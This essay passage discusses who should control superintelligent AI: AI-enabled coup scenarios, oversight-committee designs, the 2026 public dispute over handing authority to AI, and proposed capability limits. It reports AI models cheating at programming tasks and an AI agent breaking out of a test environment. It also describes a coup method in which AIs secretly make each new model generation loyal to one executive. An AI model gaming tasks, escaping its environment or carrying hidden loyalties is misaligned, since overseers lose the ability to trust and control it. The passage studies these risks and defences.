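One of Davidson's readers proposed a compromise in which a moral AI would serve as a guardian within a world government for a fixed term, after which people could keep it, replace it or do without one. The reader preferred a model that had stopped learning, so that holding power couldn't change it. But the time limit would protect people only if the guardian stepped down voluntarily or somebody could force it to.

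### Who would hold control

Whether obedience is safe depends on who gives the orders. In his exchange with Simon Lermen about owning galaxies, Alexander argued that the head of an AI company would find it very hard to gain sole control of a superintelligence. AI companies publish specifications that describe how their models should behave. Alexander expects a superintelligence's specification to resemble today's, with instructions to serve users, obey the law and defer to some kind of corporate board. He doubts that companies would have time to change their whole approach between building AIs that work like good remote employees and building superintelligence.

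Alexander described what a coup would require, using OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a hypothetical example. Altman would have to replace the alignment team with loyal and extremely competent people, because a mistake could kill everybody, including him. They would need months to change every important model without anyone else at the company asking questions or telling the government. Alexander compared this to the head of a hospital trying to get staff to poison the 1% of patients he disliked. OpenAI would also need such a large lead that no other company or country could respond. If Altman started too early, he would have to rely on a weaker team for years, and if he started too late, the government would be watching him closely. Alexander thought few people would risk prison for this when they could become trillionaires instead.

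Alexander's critics thought a coup could be much less dramatic. One pointed out that Stalin gained control largely by appointing loyal people, and that a chief executive might choose the key staff and design the board that was supposed to restrain him. Alexander replied that OpenAI's alignment staff hadn't behaved like obedient followers, since the last two or three teams had quit, criticised Altman publicly and founded competitors. Another critic said a plotter could divide the coup into harmless-looking steps. For example, the company might define its specification as the latest version signed with a certain digital key, and the chief executive might keep a copy of the key.

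A third critic asked why anyone would have to deceive the company, since its staff and owners could together align the AI with their own interests at everyone else's expense. This seems more likely than one man fooling all his colleagues. Alexander's hospital comparison doesn't rule it out, because everyone who had to cooperate would share the gains.

Lermen doubted that a specification would control a superintelligence, because developers wrote today's versions for chatbots, and training a model on examples of good answers may not make it follow the rules when it has a real chance to break them. Another participant noted that models already cheat at programming tasks. Alexander agreed that no present method is good enough, but said that if humanity survives, someone will have found one that works, and it may well be a better version of training on a specification.

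His model for what would follow is the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a forecast he helped write in 2025 as a story. In it, an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the US president, controls the AIs. The full committee must approve any change to the specification, and the AIs may not help anyone change the goals of future AIs without that approval. Every member can read every conversation with the AIs, so no member can secretly get their help against the others. Everyone has "enough", and many people become billionaires, but even the richest rank below the committee.

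These rules protect members from one another, but the members can still agree to harm outsiders. The rules also make mistakes hard to correct. If the committee has twenty members, each with an independent 5% chance of being terrible, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is. Such a member couldn't make the AIs cruel without the others' approval, but could block any improvement to a rule that was already harmful.

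*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a way to seize power that avoids what Alexander saw as the main obstacle, the human staff. Once AIs do most of the research, a chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could do the same to the next. Eventually an army could buy robots that passed every test but were secretly loyal to him, and they could help him seize power. Alexander had considered the possibility that someone would wait until AIs did most of the alignment work, but thought this required implausible assumptions about who would have permission to do what. *AI-Enabled Coups* also describes heads of state who replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only them, and small groups that keep the most capable AIs to themselves.

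They recommend rules that forbid AIs to help with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and security that holds even against senior executives. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. They think these measures could make the risk of a coup very low if work starts now. They make no claim about how many people would try to seize power. Someone who shares Herd's trust in most people could still support the measures, because a coup would put the kind of person willing to stage one in charge.

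### The dispute among AI leaders

This question became a public argument in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars and argue that once AI makes clearly better decisions than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Their argument assumes that the machines are value-aligned, that somebody has checked their values, and that people would be a worse choice. cousin_it's ranking of moral over obedient AI also makes that last assumption.

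Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in February that we will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had added elsewhere that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that he distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

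Amodei's reply rests on a value that none of the three yardsticks measures. He said society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Someone who holds this view would object to being ruled by Conrad, even if he gave everyone a moon, or by a benevolent machine. This view directly answers the argument from abundance, which promises people comfort but not a say in how they are governed.

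In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) doubts Amodei's denial that he supports "handoverism", which Williams defines as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Williams thinks Amodei's writing, and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, reasonably suggest support for it.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Both men assume either that people should decide even if a machine would decide better, or that no machine is likely to decide better. But neither statement specifies which people should decide. A world run by Conrad and his obedient machines would avoid a handover to AI, and so would one run by the committee in AI 2027. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans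 about human control without changing their products.

Elon Musk repeated his prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligence. This prediction assumes that a far more powerful being will be fond enough of people to look after them, much as Alexander assumes about oligarchs. Without that fondness, a superintelligence might treat people more as humans treat pigs.

Some people expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". In a lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, and he urged his audience to reject it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent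 AI to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred another outcome, but he feared extinction more. He compared AI rule only with extinction, as Habryka does when he defends a bad human winner, and both arguments depend on there being no third option.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the post warns that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.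 If so, Conrad might not really control his machines even if they always tried to do what he wanted, and who should control them would matter less than how capable they were.

Britain made a similar call the same day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that Andy Burnham wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The word "always" would rule out a moral machine that nobody could override, even if it had behaved well for a thousand years. But the principle would still permit a human dictator with an obedient machine. It therefore assumes that people are safer controllers than machines, which Davidson questions.

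In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most alternatives to a handover are worse or too unstable to last. The only alternative he considers no worse is not building superintelligence at all. Herd and cousin_it disagree about what a ruler would do with a superintelligence, but both would accept not building one for now. However, every company and country that could build one would have to hold back, which raises the same problem that Ruth and Conrad face.

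OpenAI says shared limits would keep cautious companies from falling behind. When an AI agent broke out of a test environment in September, the company paused work on its strongest models, and it says this had "a real competitive cost". But as Constantin notes, OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Rivals who would wait if they could trust each other need at least the checks. Rivals who rate each other's futures at 0.1 would also need penalties, because each would gain by breaking the agreement even if the other kept it.
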